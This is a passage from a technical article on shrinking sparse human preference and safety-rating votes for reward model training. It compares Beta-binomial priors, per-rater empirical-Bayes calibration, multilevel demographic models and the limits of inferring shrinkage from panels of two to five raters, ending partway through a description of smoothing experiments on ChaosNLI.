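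A prior based on a model's prediction can remove real dissent. The table compares the two kinds, using a prediction of 0.9 for the first response and a strength of M = 4.

| Votes (first–second) | Raw share | Prior mean 0.5, M = 1 | Prior mean 0.9, M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| 1–2 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.66 |
| 0–3 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.51 |

The prediction reduces the dissent in a 2–1 vote from 33% to 20%. Even when all three raters choose the second response, it produces a label that slightly favours the first. Shrinking a 2–1 vote reduces the dissent if the prior mean is above two thirds and increases it if the mean is below.

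A strength of 4 is high but not absurd. At an agreement rate of 0.75, it would be right if the model's predictions explained three quarters of the variance in population shares. But that figure is an average over the whole dataset. A model could predict most comparisons well and still be wrong on subjects where a particular group disagrees with everyone else, and the prior would then override that group's votes.

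Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority labels, and it gave the response it scored higher an average probability of about 0.8 whether or not raters agreed. A prior taken from that model would therefore remove dissent from many comparisons that really are contested. A language model judge has the same problem. It named a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref comparisons and 73.1% of agreed ones. Its choices can also lean consistently towards one side. Where raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

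Model predictions can help when a comparison has only one vote, and so no record of disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3 70B to simulate ten votes on each training comparison. If k of the ten favour one response, they set m = |k − 5|/5, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. They replaced σ(z) in the loss with σ(z − m), so training pushes for a wider margin when more of the simulated votes agree.

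The researchers tested the reward model on 150 comparisons. Its correlation with estimated human preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 comparisons whose prompts allowed several correct answers, but barely changed on the 44 with a single correct answer, from 0.802 to 0.799. The estimates were averages of three people's guesses about how many out of ten people would prefer each response, not votes from a real population. The researchers warn that simulated votes may misrepresent groups of users.

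### How accurate an unshrunk minority is

Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the raw vote also misstates the size of the minority. A 2–1 vote records 33% dissent, but the true figure might be 10% or 45%. If M = 1 describes the dataset, there is even a 29% chance that the dissenter holds the majority view.

For a single comparison, this reply is right. When 20% of people hold the minority view, the expected squared error of a three-person vote share is 0.053, and shrinking with M = 1 lowers it to 0.036, even though the shrunken estimate of the minority share is too high on average, at 27.5%. Shrinking raises the error only when nearly everyone agrees. Anyone reporting how divided people are on one comparison should usually shrink, and shouldn't treat one dissenter among three raters as proof that a third of the public disagrees.

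The reply is much weaker as an argument about training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested several ways of training on human votes about images. With only a few votes per image, training on the vote share did worse than giving the model one vote at a time, especially where the few votes were far from the full distribution of answers. With the full distribution, the methods performed equally well. So training on sparse vote shares can do damage, but giving the model one vote at a time is a remedy that keeps every dissenting vote, has the same expected loss as training on the shares, and requires no imaginary votes.

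The reply also doesn't justify a strong prior from a model. Such a prior may reduce the average error while consistently pulling labels away from the views of the same minority. A developer can detect this only by comparing the predictions with the votes of larger panels on the subjects where people disagree.

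## The case for shrinking raters instead of comparisons

Three votes provide little evidence about a comparison, but each rater has usually judged many other comparisons. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, nearly 1,400 participants each scored between 6 and 144 responses. Some raters are harsh, some use only the top of the scale, and some pay little attention. A developer has much more data on these habits than on what share of the population would prefer a given response in any one comparison.

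Estimates of each rater's habits still need shrinkage, because a rater with only six scores can look harsh by chance. Partial pooling estimates each rater's habits from a mix of that rater's data and everyone else's, and relies more on the rater's own data as it accumulates. The developer then uses these estimates to interpret the votes without changing the votes themselves.

### A line for each rater

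Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to people who score responses from 0 to 100. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It assumes that a rater's score for a response is

score = α · r + β + noise,

where r is the reward model's score for the response. The slope α is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset β is the rater's baseline, and because Raj centres the reward scores separately for each rater, it equals the rater's average score. A harsh rater has a low offset, and a rater who gives everything between 60 and 70 has a small slope.

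The procedure has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. Fit a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares.
3. Pull each rater's slope toward the average slope, and each offset toward the average offset.

In the third step, the rater's own estimate gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true slopes (or offsets) across raters and V is the noise variance of this rater's estimate. It is the James–Stein estimator adapted to unequal noise. Noise spreads the fitted slopes out, so Raj estimates τ² by taking their variance and subtracting the average V. If the result is negative, τ² becomes zero and every rater gets the average slope.

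For the offset, V is σ²/n, where n is the rater's number of scores and σ² is the noise variance of a single score. The weight is then n/(n + M) with M = σ²/τ², the same form as in the Beta-binomial rule. For PRISM, Raj estimates σ at 23.5 and τ² at 115.7, so M is about 4.8 imaginary ratings. If the average offset is 60 and a rater's scores average 40, six scores give an estimate of 48.9 and forty scores give 42.1. Slopes are harder to estimate. For the raters with the least data, V is about four times τ², so their own slope gets a weight of only about 0.2.

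### Predicting the scores of 1,394 people

Raj tested PEBS on the 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six scores, fitting the lines on four fifths of each person's scores and predicting the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the 100-point scale.

| Calibration | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One common line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
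| Separate lines, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 |

Fitting a separate line to each rater and shrinking those lines gave 8.58% less error than using one common line, a reduction of 2.19 points. Separate lines without shrinkage accounted for 1.79 of those points. Shrinking them added the other 0.40 and improved the predictions for 77.3% of raters.

Shrinkage matters more when raters have given few ratings. When Raj limited the number of ratings per person, separate lines for each rater needed 20 ratings to match the common line, while shrunken lines beat it with five or more. With about three ratings, shrunken lines did worse than the common line, and Raj advises using the common line until a rater has given five.

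Shrinkage loses to the common line at three ratings, which suggests a problem with the estimated weights. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) confirms that the weight τ²/(τ² + V) gives the lowest average squared error when the mean and both variances are known. With those values known, shrinkage should beat the common line even at three ratings. Three points barely determine a line, so poor estimates of V are a plausible cause of the loss.

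The gain also shrinks under stricter tests. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.88% when whole conversations were new. On the second test, P-GenRM, which assigns users to learned prototypes, achieved 8.13%. PEBS is simpler because it needs no retraining and adds no computation when the reward model is in use. It also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

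### From scores to votes

A line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. As long as every slope is positive, PEBS therefore cannot change pair accuracy, the fraction of comparisons on which the model picks the response the rater preferred. One of the 1,394 shrunken slopes was slightly negative, but accuracy was 68.34% with both the common line and the shrunken lines, so any benefit has to come from the size of the margins.

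Much of the benefit on PRISM is unavailable when raters only choose between two responses. A choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so the rater's offset cancels out. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward scores, because it comes from knowing which raters score high and which score low. The slope is still useful for choices because it determines how closely they follow the reward margin. Raj reports that the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was near zero, so a minority of raters accounted for the improvement.

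PEBS can affect accuracy if the developer trains on its output. Raj relabelled preference pairs using the corrected rewards and trained new chatbots on them with DPO. Pair accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points in a single run with a Llama model, and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with a Mistral model.

Raj derived a formula that uses data from a small pilot to predict the gain, based on the variances and the number of ratings per person. On four datasets, the prediction was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain. The clearest failure was on MultiPref, where the formula predicted a gain of 17.96% and the observed gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but MultiPref's five-point answers are not normally distributed.

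Raj names a Beta-binomial model of raters as one remedy but doesn't test it. It could work as follows. Suppose raters choose the reward model's favourite 75% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The prior strength is then

M = 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² − 1 = 17.75.

A rater who chose the favourite in 10 of 20 comparisons gets an estimate of 62%, and one who chose it in 100 of 200 gets 52%. The developer could then use a smaller slope for the second rater, though a low rate can reflect different tastes as well as carelessness.

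### When the reward model barely distinguishes responses

How well PEBS works also depends on the reward model whose scores it adjusts. Raj tested this on HelpSteer2, treating its five scoring attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as five raters. After training on coherence scores, two of three Llama-type models predicted coherence much worse with PEBS than with the common line.

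| Model | Change in error, trained on coherence | Change in error, trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +171% | −43% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% | −43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20% (not a clear effect) | −42% |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% | −43% |

The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to every response, leaving little variation to fit a slope to. Raj does not claim that this caused the failure. These results are weak evidence about human raters because they come from attributes rather than people, and on PRISM itself, PEBS improved predictions with a small Llama model. Still, a developer can easily check how much the reward scores vary before fitting lines to them.

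### Raters far from the average

PEBS predicted better than the common line for 71.9% of the PRISM participants and worse for 28.1%. The common line is the result of full shrinkage, so moving away from the average made predictions worse for the 28.1%, although Raj presents this as a drawback of shrinkage. Comparing the shrunken lines with separate lines better measures how shrinkage affects unusual raters. The separate lines did at least as well for 22.7% of people.

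Fairall and Glinnan give the exact condition under which shrinkage hurts one person. If a rater's true offset is a distance d from the average, shrinkage has a lower expected squared error than the rater's own estimate only if

d² < V · (1 + w)/(1 − w).

With w = τ²/(τ² + V), the right-hand side simplifies to 2τ² + V. For a PRISM rater with six scores, shrinkage helps if the true offset is within 18 points of the average. If offsets are normally distributed, about one rater in ten falls outside that range.

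For a rater 30 points from the average, the typical error with six scores is 9.6 points without shrinkage and 14.3 with it. With 40 scores, the errors are 3.7 and 4.6. Shrinkage therefore adds less error for unusual raters who have more scores, but people from underrepresented groups may have the fewest. Raters with few scores also have less influence on the average, because PEBS weights each rater by 1/V. For offsets, someone with 144 scores counts 24 times as much as someone with six.

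Raj recommends auditing minority raters when decisions depend on rare, extreme views. An audit could compare the three kinds of line on held-out scores from each group, because an average over all raters would hide a loss in a small group.

### Pulling toward a group's mean

A developer who knows which group a rater belongs to can shrink toward that group's mean instead of the population's. Suppose 20% of all raters call one kind of chatbot reply unsafe, but 70% of one group do. Two members of the group judge a new reply of this kind, and the developer wants to estimate what share of the group would call it unsafe. The table uses a prior strength of four imaginary votes for both means.

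| Votes for "unsafe" | Raw share | Pulled toward the population (20%) | Pulled toward the group (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Shrinking toward the population mean turns two votes for "unsafe" into an estimate that most of the group considers the reply safe. Shrinking toward the group's own mean prevents this, but it also pulls two votes for "safe" almost to an even split, so members who disagree with their group lose influence.

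The group's mean is also an estimate, and if the group has few members, it needs to be shrunk toward the population mean. A multilevel model does all of this shrinkage by estimating individuals, groups and the population together.

### Multilevel models of safety ratings

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted multilevel models to the safety ratings in DICES, a dataset created to study how different populations perceive safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). The ratings come from 252 people in the United States and India, who judged 1,340 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters who judged it, 70% called it unsafe, compared with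 36% of the 25 White raters.

The models treat each answer (safe, unsure or unsafe) as a point on a hidden scale of perceived danger. That point is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the rater, an effect for the conversation and random noise. The rater effects come from a shared normal distribution, which pulls the estimates for raters with little data toward the overall average. When the models include demographic traits, they instead pull each rater's estimate toward the prediction for people with the same traits.

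Raters differed almost as much as conversations did. The standard deviation was about 0.85 for rater effects and 0.89 for conversation effects, on a scale where random noise has a standard deviation of 1. If an average rater would call a conversation unsafe half the time, a rater one standard deviation stricter would call it unsafe 80% of the time. A vote from an unknown rater therefore depends nearly as much on the rater as on the conversation.

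Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics strongly predict safety judgments, mainly in combination. For example, South Asian women reported more unsafe conversations than White raters, and East Asian women reported fewer. But these traits did not explain most of the differences between individuals. The standard deviation of rater effects was originally 0.85. It was 0.90 after the researchers added each trait separately and 0.81 after they let race interact with the others. The comparison with 0.85 is approximate because 44 raters did not report their race or ethnicity.

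Small groups also remain hard to measure. The study had ten Indigenous raters. Among raters with no more than a high-school education, being Indigenous rather than White multiplied the estimated odds of a more severe rating by a further 3.12 (95% interval 0.79 to 15.71). Shrinkage makes such estimates less extreme, but *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that using it this way requires assumptions that are likely to fail.

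### How much a group mean adds

Several studies suggest that a group's mean predicts an individual only slightly better than the population's mean does. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted similar models to several safety datasets and found that including demographics reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average. In PRISM, Raj tested six traits against the fitted slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added group-specific layers to a model that predicts individual raters' toxicity judgments, but the layers did not significantly improve the model.

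A reduction of 5.25% would barely change the shrinkage. With PRISM's figures for offsets, it would raise the prior strength from 4.8 imaginary ratings to 5.0. The group mean would also need many raters to get much weight. Even if the developer knew every rater's habits exactly, a group's own mean would get a weight of 0.36 with ten members and 0.85 with 100.

However, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected judgments of AI-generated images from a large and varied pool of raters and found demographics to be a crucial proxy for differing views. Both findings can hold if groups disagree sharply about some content and agree about the rest. A single effect per rater averages over everything that person judged, so raters from a group that objects mainly to jokes about lynching would have nearly average effects.

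The solution is to let group effects vary with the content, as Homan and colleagues did using experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. Between benign and extreme conversations, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose by 33 percentage points for Indigenous raters (from 20% to 53%) but by only 11 points for White raters. Pooling toward a group's mean is most useful when the developer calculates that mean separately for the subjects on which the group differs.

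### What a developer must know about the raters

Shrinking raters requires a stable ID that links each person's ratings. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that the ID need not reveal who the rater is, and that developers have this information when they collect the data. They lose it when they keep only vote shares or majority labels. Pooling by group also requires personal details, which some raters will not want to give.

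The developer must also be able to separate a rater's habits from the material the rater happened to see. Someone who scored only bad responses will have a low average even if they aren't harsh. PEBS handles this partly through the reward model's scores, and the DICES models rely on many people judging the same conversations. Assigning comparisons at random helps in both cases.

Finally, the developer must know whose preferences the model will predict, because PEBS learns only about people who have already given ratings. For a new person, it can only use the common line. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar limit for language models trained to predict individual judgments. Giving the model a rater's identity improved predictions for raters seen in training and helped the model reflect their disagreements, but neither identity nor demographics helped with new raters.

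Barreto and colleagues designed a reward model for new users that learns a set of reward features from everyone's choices. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of those features. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights from a few of that user's choices. Different weights can reverse the order of two responses, which a PEBS line can't do, so this method can serve people who want opposite things.

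Their theory also supports a different way of collecting data, in which every rating comes from a newly sampled rater. For a fixed number of ratings, this gives the lowest error bound, because more ratings from the same people cannot remove the error that comes from sampling only those people. PEBS needs at least five ratings from a person before it helps, so a developer has to choose between learning the habits of a few raters well and covering the population broadly.

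## Whether two to five votes can reveal the right amount of shrinkage

The Beta-binomial rule gives a label for every possible vote from the agreement rate A only because it assumes that population shares follow a Beta distribution. Without that assumption, a developer can still calculate from A how much to shrink on average, but not the right label for a 2–1 vote.

### Three datasets with the same votes

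Three hypothetical datasets each have three raters per comparison and an agreement rate of 0.75. In the mixed dataset, the whole population agrees on half of the comparisons and splits evenly on the other half (p = 0.5). In the Beta dataset, the shares follow the Beta distribution with m = 1/2 and M = 1. In the 85–15 dataset, every comparison has a better answer that 85.4% of raters pick.

In all three datasets, 62.5% of panels are unanimous and 37.5% split 2–1. The best labels are different for each, but a developer who saw only the votes could not tell the datasets apart, even with a billion comparisons.

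| Dataset | 2–1 becomes | 3–0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Beta | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 85–15 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

In the mixed dataset, raters can disagree only when the population is evenly split, so the best label for a 2–1 vote is 0.5. A 3–0 vote comes from a unanimous population 80% of the time and from an evenly split one 20% of the time, so its best label is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

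When a vote splits 2–1 in the 85–15 dataset, the two opposing votes cancel out, and the remaining vote has an 85.4% chance of being for the better answer. The best label is therefore 0.854² + 0.146² = 0.75. The raw share is only 0.667, so shrinking it toward one half makes the label worse.

If the distribution is symmetric around one half, the agreement rate A links the two labels. At A = 0.75, the best 3–0 label is 1 minus one fifth of the best 2–1 label. The mixed and 85–15 datasets are the two extremes, so the 2–1 label is uncertain by 0.25 but the 3–0 label by only 0.05. At other agreement rates, the best 2–1 label can be anything from 0.5 to A. Raising a 2–1 label above its raw vote share of two thirds can therefore be right only if A is above two thirds.

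### The cost of guessing the wrong shape

The Beta-binomial rule is a safe choice when the shape of the distribution of population shares is unknown. At A = 0.75, its expected squared error is 0.031 in all three datasets, compared with 0.042 for the raw vote share. Its error is the same in all three because the error of a straight-line rule depends only on the spread of the population shares, which A determines.

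A developer who knew the shape could lower the error to 0.025 by using the right labels for the mixed or the 85–15 dataset. But using the mixed labels on the 85–15 dataset, or the reverse, raises the error to 0.050, which is worse than not shrinking at all. The Beta-binomial labels are therefore safer for a developer with no evidence about the shape.

The shape matters less for averages over a whole dataset. Lourie and colleagues tested this in simulations of their method for estimating the best score any model could get. With three raters per example, the estimated accuracy and cross-entropy were each off by 1.1%. When the true distribution was a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of the single one they had assumed, the errors were 1.1% and 0.4%. These small errors are weak evidence that the label for a particular vote pattern is accurate, because mistakes on split and unanimous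 votes can offset each other in an average.

### One vote short

For any distribution of population shares, the best estimate after k of n raters choose the first response is

E[p^(k+1) · (1 − p)^(n−k)] / E[p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)],

where E is the average over all comparisons. The developer can work out the denominator by counting how often k of n votes occurs. The numerator is the problem, because multiplying it out gives a term in p^(n+1).

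The jth moment of the distribution is the average of p^j. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show how to estimate moments from small panels. The estimate of the second moment uses the fraction of rater pairs within a panel in which both raters chose the first response. The estimate of the third moment uses the same fraction for groups of three. A panel that votes 2–1 for the first response contributes 1/3 to the second-moment estimate, because both raters chose that response in one of its three pairs. Squaring the panel's vote share would instead give 4/9, and squared vote shares are too high on average. A panel of three has no groups of four, so it provides no estimate of the fourth moment. Ye and Bickel (2021) note in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* that this limit remains even with an unlimited number of comparisons.

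The statistician Herbert Robbins had met the same obstacle in the paper that gave empirical Bayes its name, published in the same 1956 proceedings as Stein's theorem. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, wanted to find the best estimate without assuming a form for the prior. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which have no upper limit, the observed frequencies are enough. For yes-or-no trials, the formula is

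estimate = (k + 1)/(n + 1) × P(k + 1 of n + 1) / P(k of n).

After a 3–0 vote, this is the probability of four votes out of four divided by the probability of three out of three. That ratio is the chance that a fourth rater would agree with the first three, but only three raters voted.

Robbins's solution was to hold out one trial from each set, use the full sets to learn the prior, and estimate from the remaining trials. This loses little when each set has many trials, but with three raters the developer would have to label each comparison from two votes. At A = 0.75, the best labels from two votes have an expected squared error of 0.042, the same as raw shares from three votes, so holding out a vote from every comparison would cancel the benefit of shrinkage.

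### Why panels of two and four are easier

When the distribution of p is symmetric around one half, each odd moment follows from the moments below it. Symmetry therefore supplies the missing moment for panels with an even number of raters, which is the third moment for two votes and the fifth for four. At A = 0.75, the best label for a 2–0 vote is 0.833 in all three datasets, the same value the Beta-binomial rule gives.

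This does not help with panels of three or five, because calculating their labels requires the fourth moment for three votes and the sixth for five. The unknown moment matters much less with five votes than with three. The table gives the possible range of each label at A = 0.75. The five-vote rows assume that the observed votes match what the Beta distribution predicts.

| Vote | Lowest best label | Beta-binomial label | Highest best label |
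|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 3–0 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.90 |
| 3–2 | 0.54 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| 4–1 | 0.73 | 0.750 | 0.77 |
| 5–0 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.919 |

A developer also cannot test the Beta assumption with three votes. If the distribution is symmetric, the developer can learn only how often three-person panels are unanimous, and can match any rate from 25% to 100% by choosing M, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the shape is right. A test is possible with four votes because the rate of ties depends on the shape. At A = 0.75, 18.8% of four-person panels would tie 2–2 in the mixed dataset, 14.1% in the Beta dataset and 9.4% in the 85–15 dataset.

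With one vote per comparison, the developer cannot even estimate the average amount of shrinkage. If half of all votes go to the first response, the population might be evenly split on every comparison, which makes M infinite. Or it might agree completely on every comparison and prefer the first response in half of them, which makes M zero. Single votes look the same in both cases because they provide only the first moment, the prior mean, and M depends on the second moment.

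### Why more comparisons do not help

Tian and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately any method can recover the distribution of population shares. They measure error by earth mover's distance, the average distance that the shares in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. With t votes per comparison, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some distribution, however many comparisons there are. This bound is 0.125 for two votes, 0.083 for three and 0.05 for five.

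The proof uses two distributions that have the same first t moments but are more than 1/(2t) apart. They produce the same votes with the same probabilities, so no method can do better than guessing which one produced the votes. For example, the mixed and 85–15 datasets are 0.25 apart, so any single estimate must be off by at least 0.125 for one of them.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that choosing the distribution that makes the votes most probable achieves an error of order 1/t when there are enough comparisons, so the limit is the right order of magnitude. But the guarantees are of little practical use for such small panels. Tian and colleagues' error bound for their own method is at least π/t, which for three votes exceeds 1, the largest error possible. Vinayak and colleagues also point out that many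 distributions can fit the same vote counts equally well, so the single best-fitting curve that software returns may be an arbitrary choice.

The limit concerns the worst case, and some distributions are easy to recover. If two raters agree on only half of all comparisons, every comparison must be a coin flip. Tian and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the sexes of puppies in about 8,000 Norwegian litters, where the estimated moments were indistinguishable from what they would be if each puppy's sex were a fair coin flip. They also recovered the distribution of delay rates for 25,156 flights very closely from six to ten records per flight, checking it against at least 50 records for each, but even six records provide far more information than three votes.

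Assuming a shape for the distribution of population shares can narrow the range of possible best labels, which collecting more comparisons cannot do. Ye and Bickel study U-shaped distributions, with more items near 0 and 1 than in the middle, because their genetic data look that way. If population shares never become less common from one half toward 0 or 1, then at A = 0.75 the best 2–1 label must be between 0.60 and 0.69, and the best 3–0 label between 0.86 and 0.88. The assumption is reasonable for comparisons that mostly have a clear favourite. It would fail for a dataset that combines easy factual questions with pairs of nearly identical responses, because the nearly identical pairs would create a peak at one half.

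### Bounds in hiring experiments

Labor economists face the same problem when they look for discrimination. They send a few fictitious applications to each of thousands of jobs and record which ones get a callback. In *Audits as Evidence* (2019), Kline and Walters work out which moments of the distribution of callback rates each experimental design can identify. They then calculate the range of conclusions that fit those moments, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

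In one experiment, each job received four applications, two with distinctively white names and two with distinctively Black names. An employer who ignored race and called back two of the four would pick the two white applicants one time in six. Kline and Walters estimate that, among employers who call back two applicants, at most 56% ignore race and 34% call back only the white pair. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an employer who calls back only the white pair ignores race is at most (1/6) × 0.56/0.34, or about 27%.

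Such bounds can be fragile because the moments are also estimates. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, rechecked two results from the published version of the work, *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021), using data from Mexico City. Originally, an employer who called back one woman and no men was estimated to have at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. After Gu and colleagues allowed for sampling error, that lower bound fell to 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, it fell only from 97% to 88%.

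The range for a 2–1 label is less sensitive to sampling error because it runs from one half to the agreement rate, A. An error of 0.03 in A moves the upper end by 0.03 and does not change the lower end. A developer who reports a range should still include the sampling error.

### Asking one more rater

The best label for a vote pattern is the chance that another rater would choose the first response. A developer can therefore measure it by getting a fourth vote on a random sample of comparisons with three votes and counting how often the new rater agrees with the majority. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 comparisons at A = 0.75.

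| Dataset | Fourth rater agrees after 3–0 | Fourth rater agrees after 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 563 of 625 (90%) | 188 of 375 (50%) |
| Beta | 547 of 625 (87.5%) | 234 of 375 (62.5%) |
| 85–15 | 531 of 625 (85%) | 281 of 375 (75%) |

Split votes are more informative than unanimous ones. The standard error of the agreement rate after a 2–1 vote is about 0.025, so neighbouring rows are five standard errors apart. After a 3–0 vote, they are only about two apart. If the developer already knows A, it makes sense to collect the extra votes on split panels. Two hundred extra votes give a standard error of 0.034 for the 2–1 label. The 3–0 label can then be calculated from the 2–1 label, and an error of 0.034 in the 2–1 label changes the 3–0 label by only 0.007.

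If some comparisons already have four votes, the developer can hide each vote in turn and check whether it agrees with the majority of the other three. A 4–0 panel gives four agreements after a 3–0 vote. A 3–1 panel gives three agreements after a 2–1 vote and one disagreement after a 3–0 vote. A 2–2 panel gives four disagreements after a 2–1 vote. Suppose that of 100 comparisons, 55 are unanimous, 31 split 3–1 and 14 tie. The rate of agreement is then 220/251, or 0.88, after a 3–0 vote and 93/149, or 0.62, after a 2–1 vote. The four cases from one panel are not independent, so the precision of these rates depends on the number of comparisons, not the number of cases.

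This works only if the hidden or extra vote could have come from anyone in the pool. It would fail on MultiPref, which mixes experts with crowd workers, and on NVIDIA's filtered data.

The extra vote must also come from a different person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that whenever raters have lasting differences of opinion, two votes from the same rater disagree less often than votes from two different raters. A developer who asked the same people twice would get a value of A that is too high and a value of M that is too low, and would shrink the labels too little.

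### How large a pilot to run

A developer who collects second votes to measure A has to decide how many to pay for. The number of agreements in n independent comparisons follows a binomial distribution, the model that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses for checking raters against an expert. The standard error of the agreement rate is therefore

√(A(1 − A)/n).

For 1,000 comparisons at A = 0.75, the standard error of A is 0.014. The 95% range for A runs from about 0.72 to 0.78, and M falls from 1.24 to 0.81 across that range. Under the Beta-binomial rule, the 3–0 label could then be between 0.85 and 0.89, and the 2–1 label between 0.62 and 0.63. For the 2–1 label, uncertainty about the shape of the distribution is far larger than this sampling error, so after the first thousand pairs, a developer with panels of three learns more from collecting a fourth vote on split panels than from labeling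 more pairs.

With 100 comparisons, the standard error rises to 0.043 and the range for the 3–0 label widens to between 0.80 and 0.93. A developer who wants a separate M for each of ten topics would have only 100 comparisons per topic from a pilot of 1,000, and some of the apparent differences between topics would be due to chance. The developer can shrink the ten agreement rates toward their average before calculating M. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If a handful of people supply most of the second votes, their habits affect many pairs at once and the true error is larger than the formula gives, so a pilot should spread the work over as many raters as possible.

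## What happened when models were trained on smoothed, raw and majority labels

With only three votes on a comparison, a developer cannot check how close a model's prediction comes to the population share. With a large panel, a researcher can hide most of the votes, train a model on the few that remain, and compare its predictions with the full panel's answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on smoothed, raw and majority labels from ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These judgments are not preferences, and they have three possible answers instead of two. But this is probably the most direct published test of shrinkage, because Kohli added imaginary votes to some of the small panels before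 training.

### Three votes out of a hundred

Kohli trained DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 of the pairs and tested it on 467 others. For each training pair, Kohli drew between 3 and 50 raters at random from the 100 and used their vote shares as the target. Kohli trained other models on all 100 votes or on the majority answer alone. Each result for a small panel averages 25 runs, one for each combination of five starting points for the model and five random draws of raters.

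The first measure is the KL divergence between the full panel and the model:

KL = Σ h · ln(h/q),

where h is the share of the 100 raters who chose an answer, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the three answers. A perfect match scores 0. If the raters split 62%, 25% and 13%, a prediction of 80%, 15% and 5% scores 0.09, and a prediction of 90%, 7% and 3% scores 0.28.

The second measure shows whether the model is less certain about pairs on which the raters disagree more. For each pair, Kohli calculates the entropy of the raters' answers and the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the three answers are equally likely. The measure is the correlation between the two entropies across the test pairs.

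| Training labels | KL | Correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 raters | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 raters | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 raters | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 raters | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 raters | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 raters | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

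A model trained on the raw votes of three people was much better than one trained on the majority answer of all 100. Three raters' votes gave 81% of the possible improvement in KL, but only 51% of the possible improvement in correlation. Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular answers.

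The results also suggest that the model pooled information across sentence pairs. The entropy of a three-person panel has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of the full panel. The model trained on such panels reached a correlation of 0.57 on held-out pairs, so its predictions from the text alone were a better guide to disagreement than three actual votes would have been.

Kohli repeated the experiment on 990 conversations from the DICES safety data, where raters choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and each conversation has at least 58 raters. Three raters gave 90% of the KL improvement and 62% of the correlation improvement, while ten gave 96% and 83%. Having two answers makes this closer to preference data, but Kohli calls the replication exploratory, partly because the majority label was "unsafe" for 83.5% of the conversations.

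### Adding imaginary votes

In the smoothing experiment, Kohli added a total of 1, 1.5 or 3 imaginary votes, split equally among the three answers. These runs all used one starting point for the model, which is why the raw KL for three raters is 0.160 here and 0.154 in the larger experiment.

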